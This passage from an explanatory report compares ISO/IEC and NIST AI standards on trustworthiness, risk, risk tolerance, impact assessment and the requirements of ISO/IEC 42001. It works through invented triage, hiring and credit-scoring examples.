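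Some of these differences come from the age of the texts. Jeon marks the TR 24028 definitions as early working definitions, now deprecated. ISO/IEC 22989 replaced several of them. Bias, for example, was defined as "favouritism" and is now defined as a systematic difference in treatment. The new definition is neutral, since some differences in treatment are right, as when a hospital treats very sick patients differently from healthy ones. It also fits NIST's phrase "harmful bias" better. Jeon lists no ISO/IEC 22989 definitions of safety, security or privacy.

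As of October 2026, a new ISO/IEC JTC 1 standard on the concepts of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, was at the enquiry vote. In September, JTC 1's working group on trustworthiness decided to set up a subgroup to look for gaps in vocabulary between the working group's own projects. ISO (2022) lists TS 5723 as still published, with its review closed.

### Verification and validation

Under ISO's formal definitions, verification uses objective evidence to confirm that a system fulfils specified requirements, and validation uses it to confirm that the system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. TR 24028 adds, in a note to each entry, that verification shows that "the system was built right" and validation shows that "the right system was built".

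In an invented example, a hospital buys a model to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. It wants the sickest people to see a doctor sooner. The contract specifies a test on the records of 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 needed intensive care within a day. The model must flag at least 90 of those 100 and no more than 180 of the other 900.

The model flags 94 of the urgent patients and 150 of the others. It meets both requirements, so the supplier has verified it.

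The model flags only 60 of the next 100 urgent patients when the hospital starts using it at the entrance. The old records included blood test results, which take two hours to come back, so newly arrived patients have none. The supplier met the contract, but the specification left out a condition that the intended use depended on. Validation under realistic conditions would have revealed the problem. NIST's advice on accuracy addresses this kind of error by calling for realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

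Suppose the supplier then retrains the model on information available at arrival, and it again flags 94 of 100 urgent patients. The model could still fail its purpose if the nurses were already identifying 93 of those 94 without it, because it would add only one urgent patient while also sending 150 less urgent people towards the front of the queue. To find out whether the model helps, the hospital has to compare waiting times and patients' health with and without it, because a good accuracy score doesn't show that either has improved.

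A successful validation would apply only to the use the hospital checked. Another hospital with fewer nurses or different patients might get different results. TR 24028 defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. The supplier's instructions therefore help determine what anyone has to validate.

The distinction exposes a weakness in the ISO definition of trustworthiness. Its first note calls for "verification" of the relevant characteristics and refers readers to the entry about specified requirements. But stakeholders' expectations are usually closer to a system's purpose than to its specification. Patients expect the triage model to help them get treated in time, and few of them know that the contract has a threshold of 90. Someone has to turn that expectation into a written requirement before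 anyone can verify it, and part of it can be lost in the process. ISO/IEC 22989 warns in its own entry that verification only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification.

TS 5723 reduces the problem by explaining verifiability more broadly, as being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. Validation also uses objective evidence, so it can count toward verifiability. NIST addresses the problem more directly by listing validity first and treating it as the basis for the other characteristics.

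### Trade-offs and conflicting expectations

A system may be unable to do well on every characteristic at once. NIST notes that the most accurate model may be harder to interpret, and that making a system easier to interpret can conflict with privacy. It adds that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which may affect decisions about fairness. For instance, if a hospital has records of only 40 patients with a rare disease, blurring their details to hide their identities may also hide the pattern a model needs to learn.

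Stakeholders can also want incompatible things from the same system. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those people, so the approval rates are 80 per cent and 50 per cent.

Suppose that a campaign group expects equal approval rates and the bank wants to keep the total number of loans the same. The bank then has to approve 650 people in each group, which means turning away 150 people in group A who would have repaid and lending to 150 people in group B who will not. Even though its model makes no mistakes, the bank cannot meet both the expectation of equal rates and the expectation that it lend only to people who will repay.

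Anyone with the figures can verify either result. The ISO definition requires the system to meet stakeholders' expectations, but here the stakeholders disagree, and the definition does not specify whose expectations count. If all of them do, the system cannot be trustworthy whatever the bank does. If the bank may choose, it can call the system trustworthy by leaving out the campaign group.

NIST has no formula for such cases either. It accepts that analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but says that how to respond depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should decide transparently and in a way they can justify. Outsiders could therefore ask the bank to publish both approval rates, the number of people it wrongly turned away and its reasons for preferring one policy. Readers who disagreed with the choice could then argue from the same facts as the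 bank.

NIST also calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and adds that it is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. On that view, a system with excellent security and poor fairness is weak overall, and an average score would hide the problem. NIST provides no scale for the spectrum and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It also notes that all the characteristics rarely apply in every setting. This is sensible, since a spam filter does not need the same explanations as a system that decides on prison sentences. But it lets an organisation improve a system's result by declaring the system's weakest characteristic irrelevant, so outsiders need to know which characteristics the organisation left out and why.

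### Low expectations, secret systems and unplanned uses

The ISO definition works well when expectations for a product are clear and reasonable and its test results are public, but less well when any of these conditions is missing.

A translation app that gets one sentence in three wrong can be trustworthy by the ISO definition if it meets its users' expectations in a verifiable way. The app does this if its maker tells users the error rate, independent tests confirm it, and the users expect nothing better because they only want the gist of foreign menus.

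This seems right for menus, since the maker is honest and the users know what they are getting. If a clinic uses the same app to translate instructions for taking medicine, patients become stakeholders too. They expect correct doses, so the app is no longer trustworthy in that setting, although its software has not changed. The definition can handle this case as long as someone counts the patients as stakeholders. It works less well for people who expect little because they have never had anything better. TR 24028 sets no minimum level, so outsiders learn very little from the word "trustworthy" unless they also know what was expected and by whom.

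A harmless system can also fail the definition. Suppose a company uses a secret program to arrange songs in playlists. The program has never hurt anyone, but the company keeps no records and lets nobody test it. Nobody can verify that the program meets expectations, so it is not trustworthy in ISO's sense.

The verdict can be read as a statement about what people have grounds to believe, which makes it seem less harsh on a good program. From outside, people cannot tell this program from one that secretly favours songs whose owners have paid. NIST also advises taking into account the resources that transparency requires and the need to protect proprietary information. For playlists, a company might reasonably decide that the evidence is not worth the expense, but it should then call the program low-risk rather than trustworthy.

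A different problem is that the TS 5723 definition of safety covers only "defined conditions". Suppose a carmaker defines the conditions for a driver-assistance system as motorways in dry weather, where the system endangers nobody. Drivers soon start using it in towns, where it fails to detect cyclists. The system is still safe by the TS 5723 definition because the accidents happen outside the defined conditions.

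Limiting the claim in this way makes sense because no car is safe under all conditions, and engineers can only test a claim if they know which conditions it covers. But the supplier often writes the conditions, and can make a system "safer" on paper by narrowing them. The narrower claim is of little use to a cyclist, who has not read the manual or agreed to its terms.

Standards for road vehicles already handle this better. BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality* (2023), an entry in a vocabulary for vehicle technology, quotes an ISO definition from 2019 that also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons". A carmaker that can foresee drivers turning the system on in towns therefore has to deal with that risk, for instance by making the system switch off there. The definition in TR 24028 could lead to the same result, because it has no clause about defined conditions and depends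 on whether any intolerable risk remains.

NIST quotes the narrower definition of safety, but the rest of its chapter covers some of what that definition omits. Its account of robustness includes uses that nobody anticipated at first, and its advice on safety includes clear information for those who deploy a system, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut the system down when it departs from its expected functioning. An organisation would therefore have to think about cyclists in towns if it followed the whole chapter, but not if it only copied the quoted definition into its safety policy.

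## Risk, impact and tolerance in the two approaches

Applying TR 24028's definition of safety requires knowing what counts as a risk and how much risk is tolerable. ISO and NIST define risk differently. Neither sets a tolerable level, and both leave that decision largely to the organisation that builds or uses the AI system.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's guide to managing risk in any field, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad. A company that plans to sell 10,000 copies of a translation program faces a risk in this sense if it might sell only 8,000, and also if it might sell 12,000.

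NIST adapted this definition for the AI RMF. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can still be positive. In an early paper on the framework, NIST noted that some interpretations of risk cover only bad outcomes and chose a broader one. For harm alone, NIST follows OMB Circular A-130, a federal policy on managing information, in which risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is.

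NIST's definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and magnitude. Many organisations multiply them, which can hide important differences. Suppose one system is certain to injure ten people a year, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of injuring 10,000. Multiplication gives an average of ten injuries a year for both, but a government might reasonably worry more about the rare disaster.

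The more important change is that NIST's definition does not mention objectives.

### Whose objectives count

Suppose an employer wants to fill 100 posts with capable people and uses an AI model to screen applications. The model wrongly rejects some qualified applicants, but so many others apply that the employer still fills every post with capable people. On a narrow reading of ISO 31000, these mistakes are not a risk because they do not affect the employer's objective. They are a risk under NIST's definition because the rejected applicants have lost a fair chance of a job. NIST includes individuals, groups, communities, society, the environment and the planet, as well as organisations, among those that can be harmed.

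Supporters of the ISO definition can reply that an organisation may have wider objectives than filling posts. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk, has an annex of objectives to consider, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists accountability, fairness and environmental impact among them. If the employer adopts fairness as an objective, wrongful rejections become a risk to that objective. Harm to outsiders can also harm the organisation through lawsuits and bad publicity, but only if the outsiders discover it, and rejected applicants seldom learn why an employer turned them down. Under ISO 31000, then, the protection of outsiders depends a good deal on the objectives the organisation chooses.

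ISO's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of SC 42's ISO/IEC 23894, has the same text as the international edition, including a note that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often confuses people who try to apply them. Some standards, especially those on safety, use the term only for negative outcomes.

A European committee is drafting a standard of that kind, prEN 18228, to support the European Union's AI Act. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft went to the enquiry vote in May 2026. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Its scope excludes risks to organisations, so it would cover discrimination against job applicants but not an employer's unfilled posts.

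### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds for AI

SC 42 gave ISO/IEC 23894 the same clause structure as ISO 31000, and a reader needs both documents. Where the committee had nothing to add, the clause is one sentence referring to ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 adds guidance for AI to five of the eight principles in ISO 31000, those concerning stakeholder involvement, change over time, the quality of information, human and cultural factors, and continual improvement.

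The process itself is a cycle. The employer with the screening model would go through it roughly as follows, consulting the people concerned along the way:

1. Set the context. The employer works out which laws, contracts and expectations apply, and makes an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. Since the model replaces work that recruiters did, the employer can compare the risks of the two. It also considers whether its recruiters will lose their skills.
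2. Define risk criteria, which are the terms on which it will judge whether a risk is significant. Under ISO 31000, this includes specifying how much risk, and of what type, the organisation may take.
3. Identify risks. The employer looks at what it has to protect, what could go wrong, which controls already exist and what the consequences would be.
4. Analyse the consequences and their likelihood, for example by having experienced recruiters check a sample of the model's rejections.
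5. Evaluate the results against the criteria from step 2.
6. Treat the risks that need it. The options in ISO 31000 include giving up the activity, making the event less likely or less harmful, sharing the risk with an insurer, and accepting it.
7. Monitor, review and record, and return to earlier steps when something changes.

For step 3, SC 42 provides a second annex, on sources of risk. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) lists seven: complex environments, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, system life-cycle problems, and immature technology. The level of automation matters to the employer because recruiters may stop reading applications that the model has rejected.

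Much of the other advice concerns change and missing information. Some AI systems keep learning in use, and laws and customers' expectations also change quickly. ISO warns that past experience may be a limited guide because the technology is new. Developers should therefore keep track of how people use their systems, and users can keep records over a system's whole lifetime. If contracts or intellectual property prevent a developer from seeing what its customers do, it should include that restriction in its risk management. NIST also notes that a developer often does not know how customers will use a system and may not tell them how it measured the risks.

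The guidance also focuses particularly on individual AI projects, because some of the technology is complex, opaque and unpredictable. It recommends that managers report what they learn on a project to the people who set the organisation's strategy. This is sensible, since a company-wide policy on AI risk may contain little about a particular screening model.

### What an impact assessment records

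ISO/IEC 42005 starts from the people an AI system affects. An AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers the system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. According to the final draft, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), one purpose of this work is to assure affected people that the organisation has considered these effects appropriately.

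The record first describes the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and their quality, its algorithms and models, and the places and languages in which it will operate. It then identifies the people directly affected and other interested parties, and describes the benefits and harms. It also covers what could happen if the system fails or people misuse it in foreseeable ways, and the measures that address the harms and benefits.

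For the screening model, the assessors would list applicants as directly affected even though they never operate the system. They would record wrongful rejection as a harm and quicker replies as a benefit. A foreseeable misuse might be a manager choosing existing staff for promotion based on scores meant for new applicants.

The organisation should consider a new assessment when the intended use, the data, the system's performance, the law or other circumstances change, and carry it out before making the change. If the employer officially started using the model for promotions, it would need to consider its own staff an affected group.

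The organisation still decides much for itself. It may assess only "high-risk" systems, provided it documents what it means by that. A clause on thresholds, which ISO (2025) kept in the published edition, covers "sensitive" uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people, and "restricted" uses, which laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain. The law firm CMS explains in its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that organisations should set their own criteria for such uses and a procedure for escalating and approving them. The organisation should share documentation of its assessment process with interested parties "where appropriate", so rejected applicants may never see it.

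Impact assessment corrects the main weakness of the ISO 31000 definition, because the organisation has to write down harms to outsiders even when they do not affect its own objectives. But the organisation decides what to do about those harms later, in risk management, and NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* matches no clause of the draft to the AI RMF's "manage" function. An employer could record that its model will deny 100 qualified people a fair chance and then accept that harm.

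### No fixed level of acceptable risk

In the AI RMF, risk tolerance means the readiness of an organisation, or anyone else with a role in an AI system, to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST adapted this definition from an ISO vocabulary, and it refers to objectives, which NIST left out of its definition of risk. For example, a job applicant's lost chance counts as a risk, but how much of that risk is tolerable can depend on what the employer wants to achieve.

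NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, organisations should follow the limits that laws, regulators, professions or industries have already set. Where none exist, they should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the governing body, such as a company's board, defines the overall risk appetite, meaning the amount and type of risk the organisation is willing to take. Managers then assess and treat particular risks. Risk appetite can also help shape an impact assessment process under ISO/IEC 42005.

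NIST comes closest to setting a limit in its advice on unacceptable risks. It says that development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or there is a catastrophic risk. But NIST gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", and in less extreme cases the organisation has to make its own judgement.

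In an invented example, two employers buy the same hiring model, which wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants. Each employer receives 5,000 qualified applications a year, so the model wrongly rejects about 100 people a year at each. One employer, a hospital group short of nurses, tolerates an error rate of 1 per cent, or 50 people. The other, a warehouse operator with far more applicants than jobs, tolerates 3 per cent, or 150 people.

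The hospital group cannot use the model as it stands. It could give up the purchase or treat the risk, perhaps by having recruiters review applicants the model narrowly rejects. If they correct 60 of the 100 errors, the error rate falls to 0.8 per cent and the group can go ahead. The warehouse operator starts using the model at once without such checks.

Both employers may have followed the guidance. Each examined its context, consulted applicants, assessed the impacts, compared the error rate with its criteria and recorded its decision. NIST expects users to differ in this way. In its slides on the AI RMF, NIST explains that profiles, which adapt the framework to a setting such as hiring, are based on the user's own risk tolerance.

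The two limits differ because of the labour market. The hospital group can't risk losing good nurses, while the warehouse operator can easily find someone else. But the mistake is the same for applicants, and a person with few other prospects may suffer more from losing the warehouse job than a nurse with three other offers.

The average can also hide a higher error rate for some applicants. Suppose 200 of the warehouse operator's 5,000 qualified applicants have a disability, and the model wrongly rejects 20 of them and 80 of the other 4,800. The error rates are 10 per cent and about 1.7 per cent, but the overall rate is still 2 per cent, well within the operator's limit. NIST warns that measurements can miss differences between affected groups, so a careful user would check for them. Anti-discrimination law may forbid such a gap, but the AI RMF sets no numerical limit on its size.

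A low tolerance can leave people worse off. If the hospital group gives up the model and goes back to recruiters who reject 4 per cent of qualified applicants, it will wrongly reject 200 people a year instead of 100. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces. NIST also calls for a human baseline, although it notes that this is difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The group should have made that comparison before it set its tolerance at 1 per cent.

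### Who should set the limit

NIST defends its approach by arguing that tolerable risk depends heavily on the application, changes as technology and norms change, and varies with an organisation's priorities and resources. An error rate of 2 per cent would be excellent for a program that recommends films but terrible for one that lands aircraft. Laws differ too, so a single figure in an international standard might be too lax for one country and unnecessarily strict for another. NIST adds that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because it wastes resources that organisations need for serious risks. SC 42 also expects risk management to encourage innovation, which would be harder if every new product had to meet a limit written for older ones.

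The objection is that the organisation creating the risk sets the limit and keeps most of the benefit, while other people bear much of the harm. The draft European standard prEN 18228 partly addresses this. According to iTeh Standards, it defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". It also describes consulting affected people, or representatives such as advocacy groups, as useful for setting the criteria. Under this definition, a warehouse operator that sold its own hiring model could not justify a 3 per cent limit merely by pointing to its large number of applicants.

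But the European draft doesn't set figures for acceptable risk either. It requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to establish objective criteria for it, and lets them choose the levels. People disagree about the values of society, so it's not obvious how an auditor would check a level against them. The committee evidently found NIST's point about context persuasive enough not to set limits itself.

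The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, whatever a company's risk tolerance. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison of the main governance frameworks, Dhiman (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the meaning of "unacceptable" risk to context, contracts or, in the EU, the law. Dhiman also reports the criticism that the Act categorises a system mainly by whether its purpose appears on a list, and much less by the measured probability and severity of harm. Lawmakers can therefore misjudge a system that its developer understands better.

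NIST is right that no single limit can suit all AI systems, because contexts differ, but it does not follow that each employer should choose the limit for hiring. A regulator, or a body that included applicants, could set one for hiring models in a particular country and revise it every few years. This would be consistent with NIST's framework, which tells organisations to follow such limits where they exist. The disagreement is about uses for which nobody has set a limit. For these, NIST concedes that there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable" to reducing harm, as long as the difficulties of specifying tolerance remain unresolved.

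Separate limits also miss harms that build up across organisations. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.02¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 2 per cent. Every employer could be within a tolerance of 3 per cent while one qualified applicant in 50 is rejected by all ten. To prevent this, someone would have to look at the whole labour market, which no single employer can do.

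A more modest remedy would leave the choice to organisations but have them publish it. Map 1.5 of the AI RMF covers determining and documenting risk tolerance, but not disclosing it. NIST also wants providers to document the risk that remains after treatment so that end users know about it, but the end users of a hiring model are recruiters, not applicants. ISO/IEC 23894 advises top management to consider issuing statements about its commitment to AI risk management to increase stakeholders' confidence, but the hospital group and the warehouse operator could issue the same statement. Applicants would learn more from the error rate and the limit, because they could then ask the warehouse operator why it accepts three times as many mistakes as the hospital group.

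## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 turns some of this guidance on risk into requirements. An organisation claiming conformity must set its own criteria for acceptable AI risk, assess its AI systems against them and keep records that an auditor can examine. India adopted the standard unchanged in July 2024, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full international text.

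### Management systems and their cycle

A management system is the set of connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. For example, a restaurant chain has a management system for food safety if it sets a maximum fridge temperature, staff log temperatures daily, a manager checks the logs against the limit, and someone repairs any fridge that gets too warm and finds out why it did.

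Those four steps make up a plan-do-check-act cycle. ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, use this cycle, and Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as using it too. The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 fit the cycle, although its text does not use the phrase "plan-do-check-act". Planning is in clause 6, support and operation are in clauses 7 and 8, evaluation is in clause 9 and improvement is in clause 10. According to the standard's introduction, organisations need not carry out the requirements in that order.

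The resemblance to the older standards is deliberate. In their rules for committees, ISO/IEC (2021) prescribe the same clause numbers, titles, core text and definitions for every management system standard that sets requirements, and each committee adds material on its own subject. Much of ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore appear in a standard on energy or the environment. Most of the AI-specific material is in clauses 6 and 8 and the annexes.

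The standard's requirements start in clause 4, after clauses 1 to 3 cover its scope, references and definitions. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions for an assessor.

### Scope and policy: clauses 4 and 5

A hypothetical personal-loan company with 60 employees shows how the clauses work. It built its own credit-scoring model, which approves or refuses each application, and bought a chatbot for its website.

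Under clause 4, the lender has to determine which external and internal issues affect its management system, including whether climate change is relevant. It also has to determine its role in relation to each AI system, who has an interest in its AI, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. Applicants might want a reason for each refusal and a second decision by a person. The lender decides to provide only the reason. The standard requires it to decide which requirements to address but does not prescribe which ones it chooses.

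Clause 4 requires one record, the scope statement. The lender writes that its management system covers "the development and use of the credit-scoring model for personal loans", which excludes the chatbot. Before setting this scope, the lender had to consider the issues and requirements it had identified, but the standard does not list AI systems that an organisation must include.

Clause 5 requires top management, in this case the lender's directors, to provide resources, assign responsibilities and adopt a written AI policy, which is the record required by this clause. The policy must commit the lender to meeting applicable requirements and to continually improving the management system. A promise to treat applicants fairly is optional. The directors also have to make someone responsible for conformity and for reporting to them on the management system's performance, and they choose the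 head of risk for both jobs. They must make the policy available to interested parties "as appropriate", so the directors can decide whether to publish it.

### Risks and objectives: clause 6

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", omitting the words "on objectives" used in ISO 31000. A note allows organisations to use a definition from their own sector instead. The risk assessment must cover potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. The lender therefore can't ignore people whom the model wrongly refuses, even if it has plenty of other customers.

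The lender first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard requires such criteria but leaves the method, sample and threshold to the lender. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it relies on its loan officers' judgement instead. Every month they will reread 200 randomly chosen refusals. If they would have approved more than ten (5 per cent), the lender will consider the risk unacceptable.

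The lender then designs a process for assessing risks, which must be able to give consistent and comparable results when repeated. It identifies two main risks. Wrong income data could lead the model to refuse people who can afford a loan, and the model could become less accurate as the economy changes. The lender estimates the consequences and likelihood of each, compares the results with its criteria and ranks wrong income data first.

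Clause 6 also requires an AI system impact assessment covering the model's intended use and foreseeable misuse. The lender notes that people it refuses may turn to a more expensive lender, and that staff might misuse the scores to decide which late payers to pursue. It must consider these findings in its risk assessment.

Finally, the lender sets AI objectives and plans how to treat its risks. The objectives must be measurable "if practicable", and for each one the lender has to determine who is responsible, what resources it needs, when the work will be finished and how to evaluate the results. A designated manager has to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

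This clause requires the most documentation. The lender must document how it assesses and treats risks, the result of the impact assessment, its objectives, and the controls it considers necessary. It must also write a statement of applicability.

### Annex A, Annex B and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas. Dhiman also counts nine control objectives, but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition has ten, because the life cycle area has two.

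| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data an AI system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
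| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report adverse impacts |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Use the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI |

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A, even though most of them use the word "shall". It first determines which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and adds others if Annex A isn't enough. The statement of applicability lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation can justify excluding a control if, for example, its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it.

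Part of the lender's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Included | Staff must be able to reconstruct why the model refused someone |
| A.7.4 Data quality | Included | Wrong income data can cause wrongful refusals |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Applicants may notice errors that staff miss |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Excluded | The lender built the model itself |
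| Monthly rereading of refusals | Added by the lender | Annex A has no specific check for wrongful refusals |

An organisation can exclude controls but not the duties in clauses 4 to 10. If the lender left out control A.5.5, on societal impacts, its impact assessment under clause 6 would still have to cover consequences for societies.

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control and contains much of the technical detail, including advice on measuring performance. ISO labels this annex "normative", but almost all its provisions use "should", and an organisation may change or replace the guidance without justifying this in the statement of applicability.

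One example in Annex B is the F1 score, a measure of how well a system sorts cases into two groups. Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 failed to repay. The model flags 120 borrowers as bad risks, and 72 of them did fail to repay. Its precision, the share of flagged borrowers who were bad risks, is 72 out of 120, or 60 per cent. Its recall, the share of bad risks it flagged, is 72 out of 100, or 72 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

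F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.72) ÷ (0.60 + 0.72) ≈ 0.65

According to the guidance, an organisation can decide that F1 suits its system and set a value for the system to meet. The lender's model passes if the lender sets 0.6 and fails if it sets 0.7. The lender could also choose a more flattering measure, such as plain accuracy. The model sorted 924 of the 1,000 borrowers correctly, which is 92.4 per cent, but a model that flagged nobody would still score 90 per cent. Annex B suggests basing acceptable values on expert advice and on what interested parties expect compared with existing practice without AI, such as the loan officers' past record. This would be a sensible test for the lender, but the guidance does not require it.

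### Operation, audit and a corrected fault: clauses 7 to 10

Clause 7 covers support for the management system. The lender must provide resources, make sure the people whose work affects its AI are competent, and keep evidence of that competence, such as training records for the loan officers. It must also control its documents so that staff use the current version and nobody changes it without permission.

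Clause 8 requires the lender to carry out its plans. The lender must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes come up, and keep all the results. It must also control any outside services relevant to its management system.

Clause 9 requires three kinds of checking, each of which leaves records:

- monitoring and measurement, for which the lender decides what to measure, when and by which methods;
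- internal audits, which test whether the management system meets both the standard and the lender's own rules;
- reviews by top management, which must consider the audit results, the measurements and any faults.

The internal audit must be objective and impartial, so in September the lender gives it to an accountant who had no part in building or running the model. The accountant asks for the records of the monthly rereading and finds none for July or August. This is a nonconformity, the standard's term for failing to fulfil a requirement, because the lender's own plan calls for the rereading every month.

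When the loan officers catch up, they find that they would have approved 18 of the 200 refused applications from August, or 9 per cent. Thirteen of those 18 applicants were self-employed. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a sample of 200 would contain 18 or more such refusals only about 1 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Clause 10 then determines how the lender has to respond:

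1. It deals with the fault and its consequences. The lender stops the model from refusing self-employed applicants automatically, rereads their refusals since July and offers loans to those it should have approved.
2. It looks for the causes. The company that supplies the income data changed its format in July, and the model began to treat irregular income as missing. Nobody noticed because the employee who organised the monthly checks was on leave.
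3. It looks for similar faults elsewhere, in this case in the lender's other sources of data.
4. It takes whatever action is needed to stop the fault from happening again. The lender repairs the data import, appoints a deputy to organise the checks and requires the supplier to announce changes in advance.
5. It reviews whether the action worked. In the next three months the loan officers would have approved seven, eight and six of the 200 refusals, all within the limit.

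The lender has to keep evidence of the fault, the lender's response and the results. It should also correct its statement of applicability, which excluded the control on suppliers because the lender had built the model itself and forgotten that it buys data. Annex B includes datasets among the things that suppliers provide, and clause 8 required the lender to control the data service regardless of this exclusion. An external auditor might have caught the mistake earlier.

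Clause 8 also has a small gap. The lender must repeat its risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but its impact assessment only when changes "are proposed to occur". Nobody at the lender proposed the change in the data. Read literally, the clause therefore required a new risk assessment at once but let the lender delay the impact assessment until its next planned date, even though the change had already harmed applicants.

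The standard required the lender to audit itself, look for causes and keep records. But the audit found wrongful refusals only because the lender had chosen to reread a sample every month. With a limit of 10 per cent, August's result would have been acceptable, and the only fault would have been the late checks. If the lender had planned to monitor only the share of borrowers who miss payments, it could have met clause 9 without detecting the wrongful refusals.

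### Requirements on organisations and on products

Two invented requirements show the difference between a management system standard and a product standard:

- On an organisation: "The lender shall set criteria for evaluating its credit-scoring model and record the results."
- On a product: "A credit-scoring model shall have an F1 score of at least 0.7 on the specified test data."

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation but none for its products. SC 42 could not have added a performance threshold, because ISO/IEC rules forbid management system standards to include product specifications, test methods or "performance levels". Some controls in Annex A come close to product requirements. For instance, data must meet quality requirements, and an organisation must ensure that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. But the organisation writes most of these requirements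 itself, and the others come from laws or contracts. If a system fails to meet its criteria, Annex B suggests that the organisation reconsider, among other things, its performance requirements. This could mean correcting an unrealistic target or lowering the requirements so that a poor model passes.

Surve and colleagues point out that a conformity assessment does not validate the technical safety or security of the AI system. They applied their 159 questions to a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles. The operator conformed on 89.9 per cent of the items, but only 34.3 per cent of those reached the category the researchers called high assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. The results show how an organisation can meet a clause with a practice that it monitors poorly or fails to connect to the technology. They don't measure how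 real companies perform, because the researchers invented both the operator and the scale.

Annex D, which covers using the standard alongside others, suggests that customers' confidence in an organisation or AI system "can be highly reinforced" if the organisation combines an AI management system with ISO 9001. The annex gives no evidence for this, and greater confidence would not in itself show that good processes lead to trustworthy systems.

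The AI RMF differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in its wording as well as its legal status. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes outcomes and actions, which it says are neither a checklist nor necessarily a series of steps. Many of the outcomes concern the organisation, but some concern the AI system itself. Under Measure 2.6, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.6*, the system to be deployed "is demonstrated to be safe", its remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and it can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. ISO/IEC 42001 has no "shall" clause requiring the system itself to be safe.

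In this respect the AI RMF is more ambitious than the ISO standard, but harder to enforce. An auditor can easily check whether the lender has its last risk assessment, but whether the lender has demonstrated that its model is safe depends on what counts as harm from a loan decision, how much evidence is enough and who has to be convinced. The lender also sets the risk tolerance. Measure 2.6 therefore describes a better result for applicants, but under ISO/IEC 42001 they have a better chance of finding out whether the lender did what it said it would.

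A note in clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the AI RMF for descriptions of the roles organisations can have, and NIST has mapped the AI RMF to the final draft of the standard.

### Arguments for and against the design

Supporters of the design can point out that the lender, a hospital and a carmaker can all follow the same clauses. The ISO/IEC rules call for management system standards to suit organisations of every size and in all relevant sectors.

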